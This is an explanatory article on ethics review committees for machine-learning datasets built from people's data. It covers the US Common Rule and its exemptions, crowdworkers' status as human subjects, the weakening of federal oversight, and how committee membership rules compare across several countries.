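# Ethics review committees for machine-learning datasets that involve people

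## What a dataset ethics committee is, and the US model behind it

An ethics committee reviews a plan involving people before work starts and can approve it, require changes or refuse it. Hospitals and universities have run such committees for about half a century, mostly for medical experiments and psychological studies. Machine-learning teams now deal with them too, because datasets, the collections of examples from which software learns, often consist of people's faces, voices, writing, records and judgements. The US form is the institutional review board (IRB), and federal regulation sets its membership and duties. Many other countries and the World Health Organization use the term research ethics committee (REC).

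### How people enter a dataset

Some people agree to be in a dataset by answering a team's advertisement for volunteers, and the team records them and pays them for their time. Many others never learn that they are in one. Software copies ("scrapes") their photographs and posts from websites, or a hospital passes on their treatment records. Crowdworkers, whom a team hires through an online platform to write, label or rate data, also contribute their judgements to the dataset, though they are seldom named.

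The main risk to a volunteer is that her face may later be used in a way she would never have accepted, and she cannot recall a file that strangers have already downloaded. With scraped posts and patient records, the problem starts earlier. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), a statement from the committee that then advised the US government on research with people, notes that someone who knew about the later uses might not have posted at all, and that a patient has no real choice because the record is a condition of getting care. Removing names protects people less than it used to, because anyone who combines several datasets may be able to identify them. A model can also infer things that a person never disclosed. Crowdworkers face more ordinary problems, such as poor pay and hours of unpleasant material. A system trained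 on the data may also cause group harm, which means treating a whole group badly, including people who were never in the data.

In a hypothetical project, a company research team and a university partner record 200 paid volunteers on video. Fifty crowdworkers label the emotions shown, and the partners plan to release the videos for download. Nobody receives a drug or an injection, and being filmed is unlikely to be dangerous. Any harm would come afterwards. A colleague might recognise a volunteer in tears, an obscure firm might use the faces to train a face-recognition system, or a crowdworker's guess that a woman looks "contemptuous" might stay attached to her picture for years.

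### What Egele and colleagues recommend

In *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, a book chapter on how to build datasets, Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024) advise the team to create a committee to review such a plan before recording begins. They place this step in the requirements stage, when the team and whoever wants the dataset work out what it is for, how it could be misused and whether collecting it counts as experimenting on human subjects.

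Members should differ in competence, demographics and cultural background. Some should know the field of application (for the videos, perhaps a psychologist who studies facial expression), and some should know machine learning or data science. If the data come from people, or their use will affect people, the committee should include people representative of the subjects, the target population, or both. Egele and colleagues add an ethics expert and a law expert. At least one member should come from outside the organisation that makes the dataset. No member should have a conflict of interest, meaning a personal, financial or institutional stake that could bias their judgement of the project.

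The clause about people whom the use affects also covers people who are not in the dataset. If a carmaker wanted the emotion labels in order to detect angry drivers, for example, drivers would have a claim to be heard on the committee.

Egele and colleagues cite no study showing that a committee with this membership protects people better than another would. They say in their introduction that passages without references rest on their own experience, and this passage links only to an explanation of IRBs and two sets of general guidelines. It is best read as advice from people who have built datasets, and most of it seems sensible.

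The recommendation is also only a paragraph long, and it gives no size for the committee. One person can meet several of the listed requirements (an outside lawyer who teaches ethics meets three), so a committee of three might comply, and so might a committee of ten. It sets no quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision, so the committee could decide without the volunteers' representative. Egele and colleagues also don't say whether the committee decides or only advises. Suppose it refuses to let the partners put the videos up for open download, and the university accepts the refusal but the company does not. The recommendation doesn't specify whether the company may revise the plan and resubmit it, appeal, or go to a friendlier committee. A team that adopts the recommendation will have to write its own rule for this.

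Egele and colleagues remark that in the US such committees are called institutional review boards (IRBs) and can register officially. This is a fair introduction for newcomers but misleading as a statement of law. An IRB must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. The law does not require an ethicist, a lawyer or a machine-learning specialist, and a member with a conflict of interest stays on the board but sits out that review. A lawful IRB may therefore fall well short of the list. But an IRB also has features the list lacks, including a quorum, written procedures and the power to issue refusals that the institution's own officials cannot overrule. A committee that a company assembles from the list does not gain these by calling itself an IRB.

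### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

Ethics review has a mostly medical history. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe the course of the untreated disease. The researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and continued to withhold penicillin after it became the standard cure. Some review by fellow scientists existed under a 1966 Public Health Service policy, but the study continued until a newspaper story brought it to an end.

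Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. The Act made review by an institutional board a condition of Public Health Service funding for research on people. It also created a national commission to identify the principles that should guide such research. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 sets out three principles.

Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those whose ability to do so is limited. In practice, this leads to informed consent. The 200 volunteers' consent to being filmed does not cover letting others download the footage. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing the remaining risks against the expected benefits, so someone has to ask what the open release adds that a more restricted one would not. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, which leads to scrutiny of how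 researchers choose their subjects. The Tuskegee men are the standard example of a group that researchers chose because it was poor and within reach. A video team that recruits wherever volunteers cost least raises a similar concern, though the stakes are much smaller.

Unlike principles alone, the Common Rule is binding. It is the federal policy on research with human subjects, codified at 45 CFR part 46, subpart A. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in June 1991 and, according to the Federal Register (2024), 15 other agencies joined it in adopting identical rules. The policy mainly requires IRB review, informed consent documented by the researcher, and a written promise of compliance from the institution.

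The rule then stayed almost unchanged for about 25 years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that this became awkward because health researchers were spending less of their time with patients and more of it with databases and stored tissue. The agencies published a revision in January 2017. It is usually called the "2018 Common Rule" because it was to apply from January 2018, but the agencies postponed the compliance date to January 2019. The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) gives the aims as better protection of subjects and less burden and delay for investigators. These aims can conflict. Among other changes, the revision introduced "broad consent", which lets a person agree in advance to future studies that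 cannot yet be described in detail.

The definition of "identifiable" matters especially to anyone who builds datasets, because a human subject is, roughly, a living person whom a researcher studies through direct contact or through identifiable private information. The revised rule requires the agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year and at least every four years after that. In October 2022 SACHRP called the re-examination overdue and judged that much AI research complies with the rule but does not necessarily protect people adequately. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed re-identification by new technology and the use of private information to develop AI as issues for policymakers to consider.

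### Whom the rule binds

The Common Rule covers research involving people only when a participating federal agency conducts or supports it. Separate Food and Drug Administration regulations cover studies of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. If a federal grant pays for the university's part of the video project, the Common Rule applies to that part. If the company pays for everything, the Common Rule does not by itself require IRB review, although the university may well require it under its own policy.

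Until recently, an institution could tick a box on a federal form to commit to applying the Common Rule to all its research with human subjects, whatever the source of funding. This allowed the federal oversight office to look into privately funded work as well. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Request. 30-Day Public Comment Request* (2025) announced the plan to drop the box, and the new form went live in spring 2026. A university can still hold privately funded projects to the same standard under its own policy, but the federal office does not enforce that commitment. The change removes one of the few ways a federal official might have come to look into a company-funded dataset with a university partner.

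### What registration and an assurance are worth

The oversight office is the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of HHS. It handles two kinds of paperwork, and people outside the field easily mistake either one for official approval.

An organisation registers an IRB by filing contact details, the chair's name and approximate numbers of staff and active projects. It then receives an identifying number, under which it may list several boards, and an entry in a public database. A board must be registered before it can review HHS-funded research under an institution's assurance. Registration is not accreditation, since OHRP does not observe the board's work before listing it. Nor does registration make a privately funded dataset subject to the Common Rule.

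The other document is the Federalwide Assurance, in which an institution promises the government that it will follow the rules. OHRP's *Terms of the Federalwide Assurance for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2025) apply whenever the institution takes part in non-exempt research that an agency under the Common Rule conducts or supports. The assurance makes the institution eligible for federal money for such research. According to OHRP's web page *FWAs*, approval means only that the institution has submitted the required documents, and OHRP has made no finding that it complies. The 2025 notice estimates that the new, shortened form takes 20 minutes to fill in and will have about 13,000 respondents. Institutions no longer use the form to state their ethical principles or designate the IRB that will review their research. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) presents the changes as reducing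 unnecessary burden, in line with the 2018 revision.

If the company in the video project announces that a "federally registered IRB" has approved its plan, "federally registered" means only that the board exists and has a registration number. A volunteer would learn more by asking who sits on the board and what it required the company to change.

Funding is the stronger means of enforcing review. Chapman University's *Proposal Preparation Updates From Federal Sponsors* lists a February 2026 reminder from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, that an institution must certify IRB approval before it spends grant funds on non-exempt work with human subjects. A company that funds its own research does not face this requirement.

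### The federal office since 2025

There is now less supervision behind the paperwork than there was. HHS terminated SACHRP, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, effective March 31, 2025. The committee dated from 2003 and consisted of expert volunteers. Bourque and Hesse (2025) note in *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* that its recent subjects included the use of artificial intelligence. In all, HHS disbanded 77 advisory boards in 2025, more than a quarter of its total, compared with two in fiscal year 2024, according to a count by the journal Nature in Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. SACHRP's recommendations, which were always only advisory, remain on the HHS website, including its 2022 statement on AI.

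OHRP still exists but is much reduced. In mid-2025 the advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that the office had about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength. Its director, Molly Klote, was dismissed after six months in the post, effective July 18, 2025. Defino (2025) reported in *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* that Klote had just arranged for another department to fund a new staff member to study provisions of the revised rule.

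In 2021 OHRP learned of a suicide in a drug study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute. Its investigators found failures well beyond that study, including in how the institute's own ethics board reviewed research, and OHRP put a hold on all HHS-funded clinical research there. The former head of the compliance division estimated that this one investigation took up 60 to 70 percent of the division's time, according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. With ten people, the present office seems unlikely to manage two such investigations at once, let alone look for problems in a video dataset on its own initiative. It still operates, though. HHS's spring 2026 newsletter tells institutions how to report incidents and says that OHRP judges whether their corrective actions are adequate.

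HHS is also considering a revision of the Common Rule. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* describes wider exemptions for certain low-risk research and easier handling of very small changes to approved plans. The federal agenda lists the revision at the proposed-rule stage. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a hostile commentary that quotes from the agenda entry, reports that HHS had published no text as of September 20, 2026. It also reports that the department wants to redefine "undue influence", the improper pressure or inducement that can spoil a person's consent. Gill sees this as a favour to industry, which is hard to judge without the text. If federal money supports the video project, the wider exemptions could affect it because many boards would call filming volunteers low-risk, and the new definition could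 affect it because the volunteers are paid.

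## When making a dataset counts as research on human subjects

A federally funded dataset plan needs IRB review only if the project is research, involves human subjects, and falls outside a list of exemptions. A team checks these conditions in order, because each one matters only if the project meets the one before it.

### Is it research?

HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), the official text of section 46.102, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Generalizable knowledge applies beyond the people or cases studied. Because the definition is based on the investigation's purpose, making a dataset can count as research even if nobody learns anything from it.

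The definition explicitly excludes a few activities. Journalists and biographers who collect information about particular individuals are not doing research. Neither is a police force that compiles photographs solely for criminal investigations under legal authority, although a university that compiled the same photographs to study face recognition would be.

Machine-learning teams sometimes argue that collecting data to train or check an algorithm is engineering rather than research. SACHRP accepted this argument only where the team will apply the algorithm solely to the original dataset. In SACHRP's view, a team that plans to use the algorithm on other people is in the same position as the developer of a diagnostic test and should face the same degree of oversight. By that standard, almost any dataset with a planned release is research, and so is much ordinary product development. Companies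 might dispute that their product development is research, though those without federal funding rarely need to.

### Is there a human subject?

A human subject is a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information in either of two ways. In the first, the investigator gets the information through "intervention or interaction" and then "uses, studies, or analyzes" it. Interaction includes any communication between the investigator and the individual. Intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for research purposes, for example by showing a volunteer a sad film. The information does not have to be private, and the investigator does not have to know whose it is, so even people who answer an anonymous questionnaire are human subjects.

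The second way requires no contact with the person. It applies if the investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" identifiable private information. Information is private if it concerns behaviour that a person could reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or may "readily" find out. According to the Congressional Research Service, a genome sequence without a name or address attached does not count as readily identifiable. Because the test concerns what the investigator can find out, the same file may be identifiable for the hospital that holds the key to its code numbers but not for the team that receives it without the key.

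How easily a person can be identified depends on the available technology, which is the reason for the re-examination that SACHRP called overdue. As part of it, the agencies must consult experts, including specialists in data matching and re-identification, and may then change their interpretation through guidance, without rewriting the rule. They must also publish a list of technologies that produce identifiable information, after giving notice and inviting comment. If the list included face recognition, a dataset team's private photographs could count as identifiable even without names attached.

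SACHRP also doubted whether identifiability was still the right concept. A researcher can combine datasets to reconstruct, in effect, private facts about someone without learning the person's name. SACHRP called the result a "virtual subject", whom researchers can study without following the rule, although such research hardly differs from research on identifiable data.

### Does an exemption apply?

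HHS (2020) lists eight exemptions in section 46.104, several of which matter to dataset builders. An exempt project still has human subjects, but most of the rule's requirements do not apply to it.

One exemption covers surveys, interviews, educational tests and the observation of public behaviour. Another covers "benign behavioral interventions" on adults who agree in advance, in which the researcher collects their spoken or written answers or records them on audio or video. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect. The researcher must also have no reason to think that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. Playing an online game and solving puzzles against background noise both qualify. According to SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), the exemption is for research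 in which IRB review would probably add little protection.

To use either exemption, a team must also meet one of three conditions. It can record the information so that nobody could readily identify the subjects. It can show that disclosure would not reasonably expose them to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. Or it can submit to limited IRB review, in which the board looks only at privacy and confidentiality. CITI Program's *Final Rule Material Changes to Exempt Determination Process* (2018), a training document, describes limited review as the route for identifiable answers whose disclosure could do harm. Klote, the former OHRP director, told Defino that she doubted limited review worked, but that she had no data and would not have changed it without some.

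A separate exemption covers secondary use of identifiable private information without consent. It applies if the information is "publicly available", or if the investigator records it so that people can't readily be identified and neither contacts nor re-identifies them. It also applies to much research on health records under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy rule. The Congressional Research Service explains that HIPAA generally requires either the patient's authorization or a waiver from an IRB or an equivalent privacy board, so a board may still review a hospital dataset. Two more exemptions, both requiring broad consent and limited IRB review, cover storing identifiable data and studying it later.

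SACHRP complained that much AI research complies with the rules without adequately protecting people, largely because of the secondary-use exemption. Exemptions give up some of a person's control over her information for the common good of new knowledge, and SACHRP did not think that wrong in itself. But officials decided how much control to give up before anyone could easily collect millions of posts and records and combine them. SACHRP expected that even the few projects outside the exemption would mostly get expedited review and a waiver of consent, on the grounds that the risk is minimal and the research would be impracticable without the waiver. If that is right, narrowing the exemption would not by itself give people much more say over the use of their data. The revision that HHS is considering would widen exemptions instead.

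### Who may declare a study exempt

*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) cites section 46.109(a) for the claim that researchers cannot declare their own work exempt and that an IRB must certify it. The section does not establish either requirement. In the revised rule, set out in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018), it gives the IRB authority over research covered by the policy, including exempt research only where limited review is a condition of the exemption. Section 46.104 mentions the IRB in just four places, all concerning limited review.

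The regulations do not specify who at an institution may decide whether a project counts as research on human subjects. In its published answers to common questions, OHRP recommends that investigators not decide for themselves, because they have a stake in the answer. Many universities leave the decision to the staff of the IRB office. Kaushik and colleagues therefore overstate the federal rule, but their advice is safe to follow, and a researcher who ignores it may well break university policy.

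These decisions can be made on a rough impression. Klote told Defino that before she built an online tool for the Department of Veterans Affairs, someone might have glanced at a plan and thought it looked exempt. The tool uses branching questions to establish whether a project is research and where to send it for approval. She was adapting it for HHS-funded studies when she lost her job, and the work stopped because nobody else was there to do it.

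### Are crowdworkers human subjects?

Some institutions treat everyone who labels data for a machine-learning project as a human subject, while others treat almost no one as one. Papers in the field seldom mention ethics review. Kaushik and colleagues trace the confusion to the medical origins of the rule on human subjects. In a hospital study it is usually obvious who is on the research team and who is a participant, so there was little reason to write a test for telling them apart.

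Some cases are nonetheless clear. In an experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, one group of crowdworkers wrote questions about a passage for 15 cents each. A second group tried to write questions that a model would get wrong, and earned another 15 cents for each success. The researchers compared the two sets of questions to learn how the task affected the workers' behaviour. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea asked people to write seven truths and seven plausible lies, and analysed how deception varied with age and gender. The workers in both projects were human subjects because the researchers interacted with them, obtained information about them and drew general conclusions from it, even if the studies might have qualified for an exemption.

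Kaushik and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers who do ordinary labelling help carry out the research and are not its subjects. Hovy, Plank and Søgaard, for example, hired crowdworkers to mark the parts of speech in a text, and trained a model on the result. They interacted with the workers and used what the workers produced, but the definition also requires the information to be about the workers, and a label that marks "run" as a verb is about the word. The researchers may also hold information about the workers, such as payment details, but they do not use it to produce general knowledge.

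Kaushik and colleagues note that researchers with small datasets often do the labelling themselves. They argue that whether a task makes someone a human subject should depend on the task, not on who performs it, so either both the researcher and the crowdworker are subjects or neither is. They give several reasons for concluding that neither is. A researcher who labels her own data does not seem to be experimenting on herself. Her labels help to build an instrument for later research and are not the evidence under study. And if producing useful information for a project made someone a human subject, every member of every research team would be one, including the biologist who reads out measurements to a colleague.

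The last point is hard to answer, but the symmetry argument is better at classifying activities than at identifying who needs protection. A doctoral student who labels violent videos can complain to her supervisor and may get her name on the paper, whereas a crowdworker paid a few cents a clip for the same work can expect neither. Kaushik and colleagues accept that labelling can harm people and want employment and workplace-safety rules to deal with it. Those are the right rules for the problem, but they give crowdworkers little protection, because platforms usually engage them as independent contractors, to whom US minimum-wage law does not apply.

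University policies differ on whether the topic of the questions matters. Kaushik and colleagues quote Whittier College as saying that interviews about things, such as cafeteria menus, may not count as research on human subjects. At Loyola University, a project counts, whatever the topic, if it will publish its data and involves interaction through surveys, interviews or observation. The same labelling job could therefore need a submission to the ethics committee at Loyola but not at Whittier.

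A year earlier, SACHRP had considered whether the words "about whom" cover each person pictured when a researcher scrapes thousands of photographs to study faces in general. It thought that the drafters never meant anyone to ask this of identifiable private information, and that asking would needlessly burden exemption decisions. It compared the photographs to blood samples that a laboratory collects to establish a normal range. The donors are human subjects even though no one is studying them individually.

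The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because SACHRP was discussing identifiable private information, while Kaushik and colleagues are mostly concerned with what people produce when a researcher gives them a task. A face in a photograph is naturally read as information about the person shown, whatever the researcher hopes to learn from it, but a part-of-speech label isn't information about the person who assigned it. The regulation includes the words "about whom", and a board that took SACHRP's remark as permission to ignore them entirely would again face the problem of the biologist and her measurements. For labelling work, Kaushik and colleagues have the better reading, though neither view binds an IRB.

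### Splitting a study in two

Under the distinction between "from" and "about", research may not need review if one team collects the data and another uses it to study the workers. Williams and colleagues had crowdworkers help build a large collection of sentences for testing whether a model can tell that one sentence follows from another, and released it with anonymous worker numbers. Other teams released question-answering datasets with such numbers too. Geva, Goldberg and Berant later used datasets of this kind to study the workers. They trained models to predict which worker had written a given text, and found that a model trained on some workers' writing did poorly on others'. Kaushik and colleagues point out that possibly none of these teams needed review, because the collecting teams did not analyse information about the workers, and the later team neither met the workers nor had identifiable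 data. A single team that both collected the data and studied the workers would have needed review.

Anonymity protects the workers against some later misuse of their data, but how the team collecting the data treated them goes unexamined. This hardly matters when workers write harmless sentences, but Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and classified the offensive language the workers used. Someone with the full dataset could infer which workers were especially skilled at writing abusive messages.

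Kaushik and colleagues would close the gap by adding the word "releases" to "uses, studies, or analyzes". A team that collects data through interaction and plans to publish material about the workers, even anonymously, would then need IRB approval. Later users would not, unless they tried to re-identify someone. Review would therefore apply to the team that has contact with the workers. The rule arguably covers such releases already, since publishing a worker's age for others to study is a use of that information in any ordinary sense. But a team that wants to avoid review can read "uses" narrowly, and the amendment would rule out that reading.

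It would not stop one team from dividing its own work. The team could submit a plan to collect everything but analyse only the labels, then remove the identities and submit a second plan to study the workers. To prevent this, Kaushik and colleagues suggest that boards judge a whole portfolio of related studies together. But, as they admit, machine-learning researchers often think of their questions after they have the data, so a team can honestly leave out a study it has not yet thought of.

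The best-known case of academics working with data that a company collected is a Facebook experiment. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, holding back some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words themselves. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the experiment in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on it at Cornell University. Cornell's IRB concluded that it had nothing to review because Facebook had conducted the research on its own and Hancock had access only to results, although the paper credits all three authors with designing the research. In an expression of concern about consent, the journal's editor noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule.

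A university team that ran the same experiment on a federal grant would have needed review. Altering a feed is an intervention, and even today's exemption for benign interventions requires people to agree beforehand. Whether the experiment needed review at Cornell depended on whether the university's researchers were "engaged" in the research. Klote told Defino, in connection with clinical trials, that no clear guidance defines that term, and OHRP's document on the subject dates from 2008. The partners in the video project could divide the work the same way, with the company filming the volunteers and giving the university only summary results.

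### Where other countries draw the line

India's national guidelines for health research, which the Indian Council of Medical Research issued in 2017, require researchers to submit every proposal involving people, their biological material or their data to an ethics committee. The committee, not the researcher, decides whether the proposal is exempt. In the US, a team collecting chest X-rays without names may conclude that its project has no human subjects and proceed without contacting a review board. An Indian committee may well exempt the same project, but it has to review the plan first.

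Canada's policy for publicly funded research comes closer to the distinction that Kaushik and colleagues want. It defines participants as people whose data or responses are relevant to answering the research question, and it excludes those who merely supply information about their organisation as part of their jobs. It is also stricter than the US rules about public material. It exempts identifiable information in the public domain from review only if the people concerned have no reasonable expectation of privacy, whereas the US exemption for secondary use requires only that the information be publicly available.

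These differences matter for datasets that cross borders. The World Health Organization's report on ethics review, *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), treats AI as a challenge to traditional oversight and makes recommendations to several kinds of institution, but a team with volunteers in three countries still has to satisfy three sets of rules.

### Four datasets

Suppose that a federal grant supports each of the following projects.

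Making the 200 videos counts as research because the partners want others to use them to build and test emotion-recognition systems. The volunteers are clearly human subjects. If the team records adults laughing at a short comic film, the exemption for benign interventions may apply, but it looks doubtful if the team asks them to recall a bereavement, since there is some reason to expect embarrassment. The faces are identifiable in either case, so the team must either show that disclosure would do no harm or go through limited review. In a limited review, the board has to find the privacy arrangements adequate, and it will hesitate if the team plans to let anyone download the recordings. It is safest to assume that the project needs ordinary review. The 50 crowdworkers are probably not subjects, since their labels are about the volunteers' faces, but they would become subjects if the team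 also studied whether older labellers see anger more often than younger ones.

Labelling parts of speech in newspaper articles is research without human subjects, at least on the reading Kaushik and colleagues defend. At a university with a policy like Loyola's, the team should expect to submit a form and will probably receive an exemption. If the text is private emails whose writers the team can identify, the labellers' status doesn't change, but the writers become human subjects.

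A team that scrapes faces from public pages has no contact with anyone, so its work counts as research on human subjects only if it involves identifiable private information. Most of the photographs are not private under the definition, because the people in them or someone else made them public. Even if a board decides that some are private, the exemption for publicly available information can apply. The project therefore avoids review on either ground, although it may involve millions of people, none of whom agreed to it. SACHRP was considering such cases when it wrote that the line between private and public may no longer correspond to an ethically meaningful distinction. The team has a weaker case for avoiding review if it adds names from another source or infers illnesses from the pictures, because the definition also covers a researcher who "generates" identifiable private information.

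The last project releases crowdworkers' labels together with a number for each worker and the worker's age, gender and region. Unlike the labels, the demographic details are about the workers, and the team obtained these details through interaction. If the team analyses them, the workers are human subjects. If it only publishes them for others to analyse, the project is in the gap that Kaushik and colleagues describe, and a careful team would ask its IRB before recruiting anyone. The team should also check whether the worker numbers are the platform's own identifiers. In 2013 Matthew Lease and colleagues showed that an identifier from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork platform, could lead to the worker's public Amazon profile, sometimes with a real name and a photograph. A team that releases such identifiers may therefore be publishing identifiable information without knowing it,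 when random numbers would work just as well.

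## Who should sit on the committee: expertise and diversity

A board will probably not notice that a worker ID leads to an Amazon profile unless one of its members knows how crowdwork platforms operate. US law does not require such a member and leaves most other choices about a board's membership to the institution.

### The US minimum

Section 46.107 of the Common Rule (*IRB membership*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) requires a board to have at least five members with varying backgrounds, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution who has no immediate relative there. The board may invite people with special expertise to help with a project, but they cannot vote.

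One person can meet more than one of these requirements. For example, a retired schoolteacher can serve as both the nonscientist and the outside member, which allows the institution's own scientists to hold the other four seats. The rule says that members' backgrounds should suit the research the institution commonly conducts, so a hospital board may be well equipped for drug trials but have nobody who can assess its first dataset of faces. The board can invite an adviser, but a member must first recognise that it needs one.

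The board must also include people who know the applicable law and the standards of professional conduct. None of them has to be a lawyer, since an experienced compliance officer may know the relevant law well enough. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires the institution to keep a list of members that gives their degrees, relevant experience and any ties to the institution. A volunteer who wants to know who reviewed the video plan could ask to see the list.

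A varied membership helps only if the members take part in the review. A convened meeting needs a majority of the members, including a nonscientist, but the outside member may be absent. In an expedited review, the chair or one experienced member can approve a plan alone, but only a full meeting can refuse one. A board may handle limited review in the same way, so if the video project went through limited review, only one member might read the plan.

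### Race, gender and culture in the US rule

The Common Rule counts diversity, including race, gender and cultural background, among a board's qualifications, along with expertise and sensitivity to community attitudes. Its stated reason is that these qualities promote respect for the board's "advice and counsel". This reason concerns trust in the board, so it would hold even if a more diverse board caught no more problems than a uniform one.

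Before the 2018 revision, the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2012) included the phrase "consideration of" before race, gender and cultural backgrounds. The revision dropped those two words, so diversity now reads more like a requirement than a factor to consider. The rule still sets no numbers, however, and it is hard to say what would count as a breach. The revision also removed a ban on boards drawn from a single profession and a duty to try to avoid boards of only men or only women, because its drafters thought the general wording covered both.

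The Food and Drug Administration had kept both provisions in its separate rule for studies of drugs and devices as of June 2026, according to the *Registration* page of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The provision on men and women is awkward to apply because an institution must make every nondiscriminatory effort to avoid a single-sex board but may not select anyone on the basis of gender. In practice, it can widen the pool of candidates, but that doesn't guarantee a mixed board.

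The diversity wording in the Common Rule very probably did not change in 2025 or 2026. The Department of Energy's copy of the rule still had it in January 2025, according to the legal website FindLaw. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service treated the 2018 version as current and reported no change to membership. HHS is considering a revision that might affect the clause, but the examples it gives do not include membership. The Food and Drug Administration's rule is more likely to change first. HHS plans to have the agency remove the word "gender" from all its regulations, either replacing it with "sex" or deleting the reference. A board that reviews both drug trials and datasets might then have to follow two slightly different diversity clauses, neither of which sets a quota.

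### How the rules compare

Canada's policy for publicly funded research, the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2022)*, is more specific about who fills the five seats. It requires two members with expertise in the relevant research, one who knows ethics, and one from the community with no affiliation to the institution. A member who knows the relevant law is mandatory for biomedical research and advisable for other fields. At the minimum size, each member may fill only one of these roles, so the outside lawyer who teaches ethics, who could meet three of Egele and colleagues' requirements, could meet only one of Canada's.

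The 2023 edition of Australia's National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research requires at least eight members: a chair, a lawyer, two community members without a paid affiliation to the institution, two people with relevant research experience, someone who cares for or counsels people professionally, and someone with a pastoral role, such as a chaplain or an Aboriginal elder. China's general measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require at least seven members, including experts in ethics and law. China added measures specifically for AI in 2026.

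| | Egele and colleagues' advice | US Common Rule | Canada, TCPS 2 | Australia, National Statement | China, 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | None given | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Technical members | Field of application; machine learning or data science | One scientist; expertise to suit the board's usual work | Two with relevant expertise | Two with relevant research experience | Experts in the relevant science or technology |
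| Ethics member | Advised | Not required | Required | Not required as a separate seat | Required |
| Law member | Advised | No lawyer required, but knowledge of applicable law | Required for biomedical research, otherwise advised | Lawyer required | Required |
| Outside or lay members | At least one outside member | One outside member; one nonscientist | One outside community member | Two community members; a third of the committee from outside | Members from outside the institution |
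| People recorded or affected | Representatives advised | Consider experts on vulnerable groups | Former participants "highly desirable" | Community perspective | Someone who knows local conditions, in ethnic autonomous areas |
| Diversity | Competence, demographics, culture | Includes race, gender and culture | Men and women; "appropriate diversity" | Mix of genders as far as possible | More than one sex |

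Canada's division between biomedical and other research gives odd results for datasets. A board reviewing a collection of chest X-rays must have a legal member, but one reviewing a computer science department's collection of scraped faces may not need one, even though consent and ownership are probably harder questions for the faces. The policy partly compensates by letting a board consult a legal adviser on a single project and telling boards that regularly need legal advice to appoint a legal member.

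None of the four official rules reserves a seat for a machine-learning expert, though a Chinese committee would need someone with closely related expertise to review a face dataset. The rules also do little to give seats to the people whom researchers study. Under the US clause on vulnerable groups, a board need only consider including someone who has experience working with them. A teacher could fill that role for children, or a social worker for people in poverty.

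US rules go further in research with prisoners. Section 46.304, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Composition of Institutional Review Boards where prisoners are involved*, requires at least one member who is a prisoner or a suitable prisoner representative. Most of the non-prisoner members must have no association with the prison. This precedent does not transfer directly to volunteers who can walk out of a recording studio, but it shows that the people under study are not too close to the research, or too uninformed about it, to have a vote.

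### What each member is there to notice

A machine-learning member should be able to work out what a stranger could do with the released files. Suppose a university plans to release videos of volunteers' facial expressions. Deleting the volunteers' names does little to protect them if someone can put a still into a face-search site such as PimEyes and find the same face on a company's staff page. Blurring the faces would prevent that, but it would also destroy the expressions that the dataset is meant to record. A member who understands both problems might suggest releasing measurements of facial movement, or letting approved researchers run their programs on videos that stay at the university.

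Egele and colleagues advise dataset builders that, with descriptive information such as the recording date or the operator's name, "the more meta-data, the better". Such details can expose bias or show that a model has learned an irrelevant pattern, but they can also help someone identify a volunteer. A committee therefore needs someone who has tried to break the privacy of a dataset, or at least studied how others did it, because a machine-learning specialist who has only trained models on datasets may not be enough.

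The legal member checks whether the partners will have the rights they think they have. Egele and colleagues give the example of a team that cannot use the data it collected because it forgot to ask participants for a signed agreement covering data use and the transfer of rights, including copyright. In the video project, a form that permits "research by the university" might not let the company train a product on the footage. If the partners extract face geometry from people in Illinois, that state's biometric privacy law may require written consent. European law allows people to withdraw consent at any time, but the partners could not fully honour a withdrawal after an open release.

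The committee's legal member is there to raise legal issues, not to act as its lawyer. The Canadian policy states this explicitly and advises against appointing the institution's own counsel or risk manager. An in-house lawyer may identify with the institution's financial interest in going ahead with a project, or may worry so much about liability that she objects to harmless work.

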